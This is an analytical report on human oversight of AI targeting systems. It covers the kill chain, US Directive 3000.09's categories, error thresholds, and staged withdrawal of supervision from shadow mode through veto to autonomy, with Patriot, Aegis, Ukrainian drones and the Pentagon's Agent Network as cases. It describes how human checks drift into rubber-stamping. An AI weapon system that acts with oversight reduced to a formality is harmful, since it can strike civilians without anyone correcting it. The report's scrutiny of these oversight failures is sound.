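# Human oversight of autonomous AI targeting systems and when it can be withdrawn

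## AI targeting systems and the people who supervise them

An AI targeting system is software that searches sensor data for things to attack. It may run inside a weapon and be able to fire it, or run in a headquarters and only propose targets to an officer. Armed forces usually have people supervise such a system when they first use it. These supervisors may approve every attack, monitor the system and stop attacks that look wrong, or only decide beforehand where and when it may operate. As confidence in the system grows, commanders tend to loosen this supervision, partly because people are slow and partly because enemy jamming can cut the radio link that supervisors need. Whether they are right to do so depends on exactly what the system takes over.

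### One engagement, from sensor to strike

Soldiers call the sequence of steps in an attack the "kill chain". Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* describes it as running from finding and tracking a target to choosing a weapon and judging the result. It can be divided further into seven steps: detect, track, identify, select, decide, fire and assess. Suppose a drone is searching a road for enemy tanks.

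The first step is to detect that something is there. Software marks patches in the drone's camera images that stand out from the background because they are warm, moving or unusually shaped. A person could do the same by watching the video, but more often people contribute earlier, by choosing which road to search and when, which determines much of what the drone can find. The software then tracks the object by linking its patch in one frame to its patch in the next, so that one moving object isn't counted as several. An operator can follow the track on a screen, drop it, or turn the camera for a better look.

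Then the software has to identify the object. It compares the image with patterns it learned from earlier examples, or with a stored profile of heat, shape or speed, and produces scores, such as 0.87 for "tank" and 0.09 for "tractor". In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, stresses that the machine matches arrays of pixels against statistical patterns and has no concept of a child or a rifle. A person looking at the same image can also consider information from outside it, such as a radio report that the enemy left the village yesterday.

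Selecting a target means choosing which object in view to attack. Deciding means determining whether to attack it now, given the law, the people nearby and the value of the target. The two steps are easy to confuse, but a machine that does the first may not do the second. Software can help with the decision by estimating the blast radius or counting the people in view, but somebody has to judge how much harm is acceptable, either on the spot or in advance.

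After that the weapon fires. Machines have long handled most of this step, including steering a missile through its last seconds, and a person can at most abort the strike if the link holds and there is time. Finally, a person or a machine assesses the result by comparing images from before and after. This assessment gets less attention than the other steps, though it is often the only chance to discover a misidentified target, such as a tractor mistaken for a tank.

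*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small piloted drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Automation removes these jobs piecemeal and in no fixed order. Outlook India, citing Ukraine's defence ministry, reports that operators of the country's newer interceptor drones still select the target and order the attack, while the drones do much of the rest themselves.

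### Who selects the target

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the targets, and sets a review procedure for some of these weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

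Journalists and diplomats more often use "loop" terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, describes semi-autonomous weapons as having a human "in the loop", operator-supervised weapons as having a human "on the loop", and unsupervised autonomous weapons as having the human "out of the loop". These terms are convenient but have no agreed legal meaning.

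A weapon with a human "in" the loop needs a person's approval to act, so it holds its fire if the operator looks away or the enemy jams the radio. With a human "on" the loop, the weapon acts unless a person vetoes it, so it would carry on in the same situation. American doctrine has begun to describe a move from approval to veto. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes a targeting manual that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The manual contrasts present systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

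Which of these categories a weapon falls into depends on its settings and its operators' orders. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that the American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly fly a whole mission on its own, but according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, its operators have in practice had to make the final call on every target. Changing a setting may be enough to switch the same machine between semi-autonomous and autonomous.

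### Why "any tank of this model" is not a selection

The Department of Defense defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as a particular model of tank, does not count.

Choosing a particular formation of tanks is different from choosing a model of tank. An officer who picks out the nine tanks now parked behind a certain ridge has judged nine specific objects, in one place, on the evidence available that morning. If the officer instead orders an attack on any tank of a given model, the machine has to determine which objects fit that description. One may be a wreck, another may belong to an ally who bought the same model, and a third may have a crew that is trying to surrender. If a description were enough to make a weapon semi-autonomous, every autonomous weapon would qualify, since they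 all carry some description of what to attack.

Homing missiles are a borderline case. Some "fire and forget" missiles find their target only after launch, but the directive still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. The human selection still holds because the missile has so little to choose from. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that it spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to seek cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks in the area that presumably belonged to the formation. It seems more natural to say that the officer's selection has expired, because the drones would again be picking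 out objects by type.

A strike in Ukraine in July 2026 raises the same difficulty. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that operators launched a Russian drone towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and that software on board chose the final aim point. Investigators found code in the recovered modules that listed the classes of object to attack, apparently including propane tanks. The drones in the group emitted no radio traffic, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that they lacked antennas for remote control, so operators could not veto the strike. The evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, and Russia has not confirmed it. Experts called the targeting fully autonomous, which is probably right, though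 an American lawyer could argue that the tanks at one named gas station are a specific target group. That argument would depend on whether the software could have attacked a different propane tank on the way.

### Software that recommends

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets but does not fire on them; a person decides what to do. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an imagined case in which analysts ask the system for targets in their area. It combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by civilians who have noticed troops moving, and returns a ranked list. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target is reported to be about to move, the analyst asks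 again, this time for options using only the aircraft already overhead. The system proposes a bomb with a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of the harm. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh this strike against letting the target go.

A decision-support system can shape the target list days before a mission and the damage report afterwards, whereas an autonomous weapon is used only once the mission is under way. Blanchard and Bruun also distinguish how the two cause harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something prevents it, but the same mistake by a decision-support system hurts nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it.

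People usually consider recommending software safer because of that extra person, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover such software. CSIS argues that the directive should cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human action, whether it sits in the munition or commands it from elsewhere. This seems hard to dispute on the directive's own logic, because if nobody has to approve the software's choice before the munition fires, the two together are an autonomous weapon system, even if they are physically separate. A June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but no new text appears to be public.

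### When approving is the weaker form of supervision

It is tempting to rank these arrangements by how late the human comes in, so that approving each target is strict supervision and letting a weapon choose is hardly supervision at all. But consider two officers. The first sits before a decision-support system that sends forty proposals an hour. Each is a point on a map with a score, and there are ninety seconds to say yes or no, with no other source to consult. The second officer releases an autonomous weapon that attacks only working military radars, inside a box of sea ten kilometres on a side, for thirty minutes, after checking that no friendly or neutral ship is there. (Weapons roughly like this are old: the Israeli Harpy drone has hunted radar emitters since the early 1990s.)

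The two officers can fairly be compared by how each affects the chance of hitting a wrong target. The first approves or rejects every target but has almost no information to judge by. A wrong proposal looks much like a right one on the screen, and people in this position also tend to accept what the machine proposes (automation bias). The second officer never sees a target, but a radar at a civilian airport on the coast is safe because it lies outside the box. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human using a decision-support system can become a "passive approver", and Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly note that the system has arranged the choices before the human gets involved. American policy allows the second kind of supervision. The Congressional Research Service explains that the "human judgment" required by the directive means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why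 a force uses the weapon, and doesn't have to include manual control.

Approval can still work better than limits. Limits rest on a forecast, so the system could attack a neutral warship that switches on its radar inside the box in the tenth minute. An approver with time, a second source of information and real freedom to refuse would catch that, and would probably supervise better than either officer in the example. The example shows only that nobody can tell from the word "approved" in a record how much supervision took place.

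### Two ways of being wrong

A targeting system can attack the wrong target (a false positive) or fail to attack the right one (a false negative). Either error can kill people. For example, if a ship's defensive system fails to stop an incoming missile, the missile may sink the ship.

Changing the threshold, the score above which the system treats an object as a target, generally reduces one error and increases the other. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is general. They describe a system that observes 1,000 objects, of which 100 are enemy tanks and 900 are lorries, tractors and the like.

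| Threshold | Tanks selected | Tanks missed | Other objects selected | Wrong-target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95 | 5 | 90 | 90 of 185 (49%) |
| 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 18 | 18 of 98 (18%) |
| 0.95 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 2 of 52 (4%) |

The wrong-target rate is the share of selected objects that are not what the system takes them to be. Raising the threshold lowers this rate, but the system then misses half the tanks. Only a better system or an easier scene reduces both wrong targets and missed tanks. A threshold too high for any object to pass would prevent the system from ever hitting a tractor, but the Department of Defense explicitly rules out that solution. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not as avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets".

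The right setting also depends on who, if anyone, checks the system's proposals. If a careful analyst checks every one, 0.50 might be sensible, because the system misses few tanks and the analyst can reject the tractors. Without the analyst, about half of the attacks at that setting hit the wrong target.

High overall accuracy can hide a high rate of wrong targets. At the middle threshold, the system classifies 962 of the 1,000 objects correctly, but 18 per cent of the targets it selects are wrong. This wrong-target rate changes with the surroundings even if the software stays the same. In a district where only 10 of 1,000 objects are tanks, the same system will select about 8 tanks and 20 other objects, so about 70 per cent of its targets will be wrong.

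The wrong-target rate also doesn't cover every kind of failure. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. The Zaporizhzhia drone may have recognised its target, a propane tank, but it failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering below.

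People make these errors too, and a fair comparison has to count theirs. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos gave the order to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same place. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that spots contradictions might have helped, but opposes letting it make the decision in close ground combat. In Ramos's view, autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse with a target, but a ruined street is different because civilians are moving about and the enemy hides among them.

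Evidence can show whether an AI targeting system is good enough to act alone only if the question specifies the task, the targets, the place, the period and the number of attacks. The system might be trusted to track, to select targets, or to fire as well. The place matters because the same software can be right four times in five on one road and wrong most of the time in the next district. The period matters because the enemy may change its decoys, or a ferry may sail into the area where the system is operating. The number of attacks matters because even at the strictest threshold in the table, 10,000 attacks would include nearly 400 on the wrong target.

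## How supervision is reduced step by step

Armed forces seldom hand the whole kill chain to an AI system at once. The usual path has five stages. The system runs silently beside a human crew, then points out objects, then recommends targets that a person approves one by one, then attacks unless a person vetoes, and finally attacks alone within limits that people set beforehand. Real programmes skip stages, stay at one for decades or go back a step, and they often advance for reasons other than the system's record.

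### From silent running to acting alone

In silent running, the system receives the same sensor data as the crew and records what it would have done, but it controls nothing, and the crew does its whole job as before. Tesla tests driving software this way and calls it "shadow mode". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon may take a page out of Tesla’s playbook and run AI* reports that Jaret Riddick, then the Pentagon's principal director for autonomy, hoped to borrow the method for military machines. Some people had told him that constant monitoring would slow autonomy down, but he disagreed, pointing out that Tesla already runs such software in the background.

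This stage produces a list of cases in which crew and machine differed. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025), a general proposal for deciding when AI may take over human decisions, expresses such results as a number. People decide each case without seeing the machine's answer, and α is the share of cases in which the two answers match. If they match in 940 of 1,000 cases, α is 0.94. A system that falls short of the target value goes back to its engineers. Because α measures only agreement, it can mislead in both directions. It rises when crew and software both mistake a decoy for a missile launcher, and falls when the software finds a real launcher that the crew overlooked. Somebody therefore has to find out afterwards what the objects really were.

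Once the disagreements look tolerable, or once there is more video than the analysts can watch, the force lets the system point out objects. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the American military's Maven system uses vision software to label possible targets in live satellite or drone footage and put yellow boxes around them. An analyst still decides whether each boxed object matters. The force can record each box the analyst dismisses as a false alarm, but it can record a missed object only if somebody keeps searching the rest of the picture, and there is less reason to search when the boxes seem to mark everything important. The force therefore learns more about the system's false alarms than about the targets it misses.

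When software detects objects faster, matching targets with weapons becomes the bottleneck. Software then begins to make recommendations, and a person approves or refuses each target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user picks a detected object, compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. The record now contains approvals, refusals and the results of strikes. It doesn't show whether many of the refusals were right, because nobody strikes a refused target and often nobody checks it later.

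This stage usually ends because threats arrive faster than anyone can approve a response, or because the approvals have come to feel like a formality. Approval can also be reduced gradually. *Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025), a plan for running small satellites, has operators approve actions one at a time, then in batches, and then stop approving whole categories of decision that they have come to trust. The project had not yet tried these phases. In military use, approving a batch would mean signing once for a list of twenty strikes, which would still formally count as approval.

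With a veto, the operator watches and can stop an attack. The evidence at this stage consists of the vetoes and the outcomes of attacks that went ahead. A month without a veto is hard to interpret, because there may have been nothing to stop or nobody may have noticed in time. Commanders give up the veto when the radio link fails too often for the veto to work, or when each operator has too many weapons to watch.

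When a system acts alone, people decide only the area, the period, the kinds of target and the number of weapons before launch. Afterwards, they rely on the images that come back to learn what happened, and a drone that explodes out of radio contact may send none. People therefore get less evidence as they give the machine more authority. A force that skips the silent stage will find it hard to make up for that later, because it is the only stage at which people judge every case without first seeing the machine's answer.

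### Other ways autonomy can widen

A system's role can expand, for example from defence to attack, while it stays at the same stage of supervision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists four older weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot: the Phalanx gun, the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, and Harpy-type drones. Phalanx protects a ship against missiles at short range. Watts told a British parliamentary committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that, in its automatic mode, Phalanx detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. A missile's path towards the ship is more or less enough to identify it as a threat. The Harpy searches for radars, and a radar's position and signal are less clear evidence that it is hostile.

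A system that targets people has even fewer clues to work with than one that targets objects. Few civilian objects share the shapes and signals of missiles and warships, but whether a person is a fighter depends on membership and conduct, which cameras capture badly. Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, marked individual people as suspected militants. Supply lorries fall somewhere in between, because the software looks for a vehicle, but the vehicle usually has a driver, who may be a soldier or a hired civilian.

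The risk depends on both the area a weapon covers and how long it operates. The land mine is an extreme case because it covers only a few square metres but may stay there for years. Dean Korsak, a retired US Air Force officer quoted by Task & Purpose, notes that a mine in the ground cannot tell friend from foe and is difficult to recall. A longer mission also allows more time for something unexpected to happen. Suppose that neutral ships enter a patch of sea at random, on average once every fifty hours. A weapon that patrols there for thirty minutes has about a 1 per cent chance of meeting one. If the same weapon patrols for three days under the same rules and with the same software, the chance is about 76 per cent.

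The number of weapons can also grow while the number of human decisions stays the same. United24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Deploys AI Drone Motherships in First Autonomous Combat Strikes* reports a claim by the Ukrainian startup Strategy Force Solutions that its winged "mothership" drone releases two small attack drones, which look for targets themselves up to 300 kilometres away. One launch decision covers both attacks. The United States is reorganising for much larger numbers. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a planned headquarters that is to unite the American military's drone efforts and start operating by October 2027. Its mission includes building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and at scale.

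### Air defence on ships and on land

Air defence has the longest history of such steps, because incoming missiles leave so little time. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, set their operating modes side by side and found them closely comparable. In simplified form the modes are these:

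| Mode | What the machine does | What the crew does | If the crew does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Detects and tracks objects | Labels each track as friend, unknown or hostile | No shot |
| Automatic identification | Also labels the tracks | Checks the labels and decides whether to engage | No shot |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Also picks out the threatening tracks | Orders each engagement | No shot |
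| Automatic engagement | Also fires at threats that meet set parameters | Can halt an engagement | The system fires |

The last two rows are approval and veto. An Aegis crew can automate the work before that point piece by piece, separately switching on automatic questioning of aircraft transponders in a given area, automatic labelling, and the removal of clutter such as weather from the screen. Patriot's automatic mode is cruder. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls it mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement once it is under way.

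Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces this to the automatic mode's origins. Engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Little at that height could be confused with a warhead, and the tolerance for mistakes in a nuclear war was very high. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and perhaps airliners. Hawley took part in early studies that supported the view that the automatic mode was too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use that mode.

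From 1988 on, engineers upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. This was reasonable in itself, since, as Hawley accepts, such engagements are too fast and too complex for a person to approve each action. But the Army left the war confident in automatic mode generally, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and then reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley argued for caution in 1992, without success. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

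The Army had good reason to let the machine act faster against ballistic missiles, but much less reason to cut the training of the people who were supposed to notice when a track was not a missile. The Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific permission, but only after they had shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied. These restrictions weaken the defense against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can obtain permission to fire.

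The Navy had a similar machine but chose to supervise it differently. Kahn and colleagues report that on an Aegis ship, several sailors work to identify each aircraft, which they can do by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. They also describe training manuals that warned sailors about faulty equipment. These practices did not rule out errors, but they show that an armed force using this technology can choose how much to supervise it.

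Over the longer run, human control has mostly decreased. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air-defence systems from around the world and concluded that operators had gone from active control to passive supervision as machines took over one task after another. They argue that this practice has created an unspoken norm about how little human control is enough, which no government ever debated or announced. Their detailed case studies cover only systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft, so the studies are a poor guide to how crews perform on an ordinary day. The catalogue is better evidence for the general trend because it was not limited to failures.

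### Drones that finish the flight alone

In Ukraine, the main pressure to reduce supervision has been jamming, which cuts small attack drones off from their pilots. Terminal guidance software takes over the last part of the flight. Once the pilot locks it onto an object, it compares successive camera images and steers towards that object by itself. CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* gives the example of the TFL-1, a Ukrainian module that keeps guiding the drone to the target a human has chosen, even if the data link fails.

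This is still a semi-autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definitions, because an operator selected the individual target. But if jamming has cut the link, the operator can no longer call the drone off, even if a bus pulls up beside the target in the last ten seconds. These drones therefore go from approval to acting alone without a stage in which the operator can veto the strike.

Early versions of AI targeting on drones worked poorly. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved into a pile of debris at the last moment. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukrainian AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. The technology then spread quickly. Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*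 (2026) dates the start of its large-scale use to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on longer-range winged drones.

The 2026 figures come mostly from the Ukrainian government. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI* reports that successful AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold since the start of the year, but doesn't give the number for either date. It also counts more than 70 AI-based systems used to strike targets. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), citing the ministry, reports that more than 200 companies make AI drones and that the state's online marketplace for military units offers 46 AI products.

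None of these is a hit rate. The closest evidence comes from a trial that the ministry held with Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme, in September 2026. Drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The pass mark was two hits in three attempts, and six companies passed. A drone that hits half the time would have an even chance of passing, so the result is compatible with very different hit rates. Shephard Media's *Russia claims to have developed AI-based aiming system for kamikaze drone* relays a Russian claim of 90 per cent accuracy, after tests on training grounds. The claim is hard to assess without the number of attempts, the distances and the targets.

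Longer-range drones have reduced supervision further, and the Hornet is the clearest case. This winged attack drone, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, can fly more than 200 kilometres. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who told the publisher Janes that Ukraine had used over 10,000 of them in three months, most with AI guidance and targeting. That is around 110 a day, and giving each one an attentive pilot with a steady link over that distance would be very hard.

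Ukraine appears to have let software choose targets. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes Nick Brown of Janes, who says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War likewise says the drone can independently select its target. Both are outside analysts, and Barros describes the guidance as partial. If they are right, a Hornet used this way is an autonomous weapon system, because the people who launch it choose a stretch of road and a kind of target, and the drone chooses the vehicle.

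The ministry maintains that a human still decides to carry out a strike. This is literally true when a pilot locks a drone onto one vehicle, but when a Hornet finds a lorry on its own, the human can only have decided to launch it. The ministry's statement therefore covers two different levels of supervision, and the level may change from one mission to the next, since RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) notes that military units decide for themselves when to use the automatic function. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain necessary for some time, partly because an error during a 200-kilometre solo flight could turn the drone against friendly troops or civilians.

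Human supervision has also been reduced for interceptor drones, which ram or blow up other drones in the air, where mistakes pose less risk to bystanders. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that in 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that an interceptor had brought down a Russian Shahed attack drone with 95 per cent of the process automated. That figure measures the share of the work that is automated, and the one click left to the operator may well involve most of the judgement.

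### Agent Network: faster recommendations

The American programme Agent Network is officially still at the stage of making recommendations. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched it in June 2026. The network is made up of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps on their own, such as searching databases and passing tasks to other programs. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. It adds that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and promises rigorous testing and oversight during development and use.

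This programme is also meant to increase speed, although there is no incoming missile to intercept. It builds on Maven, whose pace the Pentagon already counts as a success. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Stanley (2026), told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had shortened targeting timelines and helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in the war with Iran. Striking more targets in less time also means less human attention for each, unless the number of people checking them has grown as well.

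*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) starts from Agent Network and works through imagined systems of the same general kind. In one, software keeps reassigning tasks as the condition of military units changes. The number of items an officer has to watch depends on how fast the system produces them, and the officer has the least time for each when the fighting is most intense. In another, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance, and a further agent combines the results. Each plan is sound alone, but the plans may be based on different timetables. Human staffs used to discover such conflicts by talking to each other. That check disappears when the agents do the coordinating, even though no rule about approving targets has changed.

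These scenarios are illustrations, and there is no public evidence that Agent Network has failed in this way. They show, though, how a system that never fires a weapon can make much of the decision. A commander who receives three options within seconds can choose freely among them, but would need time and staff to find out what the agents left out. The revised American targeting manual already anticipates moving such software from human approval to human veto.

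### Planned promotion and drift

Four pressures to reduce supervision recur in these histories. Missiles leave no time for approval, jamming cuts the link, there are too few operators for the number of weapons, and each side fears that the other will automate first. That fear is explicit in Ukraine, where the former commander-in-chief Valerii Zaluzhnyi warned of "totally ruthless" autonomous warfare by 2027. In Washington, DefenseScoop found officials worried that China and Russia would not let ethical concerns slow them down. All four pressures make supervision difficult or impossible, but none makes the machine less likely to attack the wrong target, and jamming may well come with smoke and decoys that make targets harder to identify.

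According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining targets one day, but only once people are confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

In planned promotion, a force reduces supervision because evidence of that sort has come in. The force sets the required result before it sees the data, states the conditions of use to which the result applies, and names the person who decides. It also needs a way to reverse the promotion. In *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, people keep measuring the system after it enters service and return it for retraining if its score stays below the target. Richard and colleagues go further for agents, whose memory and tools change during use. They treat fielding as a decision that a force has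 to keep renewing, with dates or events after which old evidence no longer counts.

Drift happens when the written check remains but people gradually stop doing what it requires. Suppose that six officers review proposed targets during an eight-hour shift, for a total of 2,880 working minutes. If the software proposes 60 targets, an officer can spend 48 minutes on each. If an upgrade raises the number to 1,440, an officer can spend only two. The order that a qualified officer must approve every target is still in force, and each approval is still recorded under an officer's name, but nobody has decided that two minutes are enough.

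Supervision of Patriot was reduced both by deliberate choice and by drift. Using the automatic mode against ballistic missiles was a choice made for a stated reason. The loss of experienced crews and training time was drift, and the rules did nothing to prevent it. American policy required "positive human control" of such systems for roughly twenty years, but Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined the term and that in practice a "warm body" at the console could meet the requirement.

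Ukraine's September trial looks more like a planned step in reducing supervision, with the same scenario and pass mark for everyone. But it came after the tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes, and its stated purpose was to help the ministry buy the best modules quickly. The army had already accepted that software would finish the flight, and the trial helped decide whose software it would be. The published scenario also includes only one vehicle and mentions no decoys or civilian traffic, so passing it gives little support for letting a Hornet choose among the vehicles on a busy road.

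Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates can rise because a system has become more reliable or because officers have drifted into approving by routine. They recommend recording each refusal together with the officer's reasons. A force would also need to record how long each officer looked and what else was on the screen, because 98 approvals out of 100 are stronger evidence that the system is reliable if officers spent half an hour on each case than if they spent two minutes.

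## What official rules require before a weapon may act alone

A commander may not let a weapon act alone just because it has performed well under supervision. In the United States, senior officials must approve most such weapons beforehand, under a written procedure that the Pentagon was supposed to update by September 2026. Britain states a principle in its policy and decides how to apply it case by case. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons, although governments agreed in November 2026 to start drafting international rules.

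### Two approvals

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out the American procedure, revising a policy from 2012. According to Breaking Defense, the revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 by adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise officials, but put no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change and considered the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

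Suppose the US Army wants a drone like the Hornet, which would fly to a stretch of road and pick out enemy lorries by itself. This is an autonomous weapon system, so unless an exemption applies, three officials must approve it before the Army starts formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The drone would still need this review if the Army added a mode in which an operator picks each lorry.

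In smaller programmes, formal development begins only after engineers have finished a preliminary design and reduced the main technical risks, so the Army can experiment for some time without asking anyone at this level. But three officials have to approve the drone again before the Army fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research official. Fielding includes any operational use, even if the Army is officially still buying a prototype.

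The reviewers have a different list of conditions to verify each time. Shortened and grouped by subject, the lists look like this:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits, or else stops them or asks an operator | No separate item |
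| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use take account of it | No separate item |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimises them | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
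| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training and can understand, start and stop the system |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | The planned use follows them |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |

Two of the gaps in the right-hand column seem odd. Before development, reviewers have to verify that the drone is designed to stay on its stretch of road and that the plan accounts for civilian lorries. Before fielding, when there is a finished drone to assess, neither point has its own item. The directive's general policy still calls for enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that weapons keep to their limits, and the legal review would presumably cover the danger to civilians. But no reviewer has to confirm specifically that the finished drone works as designed.

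The directive also requires tests of the drone's performance, but it doesn't state what result would be good enough. If trials showed that one in twenty of the lorries the drone chose as targets was civilian, the reviewers would have to decide whether to accept that error rate.

### An adjective instead of a number

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and "acceptable levels" of risk from unintended engagements, but it sets no maximum wrong-target rate or minimum reliability. The under secretary for research and engineering must oversee "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The directive sets no deadline for this and doesn't require anyone to publish the thresholds.

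That official helps decide whether the Army may develop the drone but has no vote on fielding it. The official has a representative on the working group that supports the reviewers, so the reviewers could still learn of the thresholds. But the arrangement is strange, because no one could properly measure the drone against a threshold until it is finished.

There is a reasonable case for leaving a maximum error rate out of a general directive. A rate that officials might accept for a drone hunting uncrewed boats on the open sea could be intolerable on a road that refugees use, and the directive ties the standard of testing to the harm a mistake could do. But it doesn't require officials to write down a maximum rate for each weapon before they see the test results. Without one, they can adjust what they consider acceptable to match whatever the weapon achieved.

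"Human judgment" is similarly flexible, because the commander may exercise it before launch, when choosing the road and the hour. Pentagon statements sometimes suggest a stricter rule. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. This is wrong in the usual sense of "in the loop", since the directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without an operator's permission.

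### Weapons that skip the senior review

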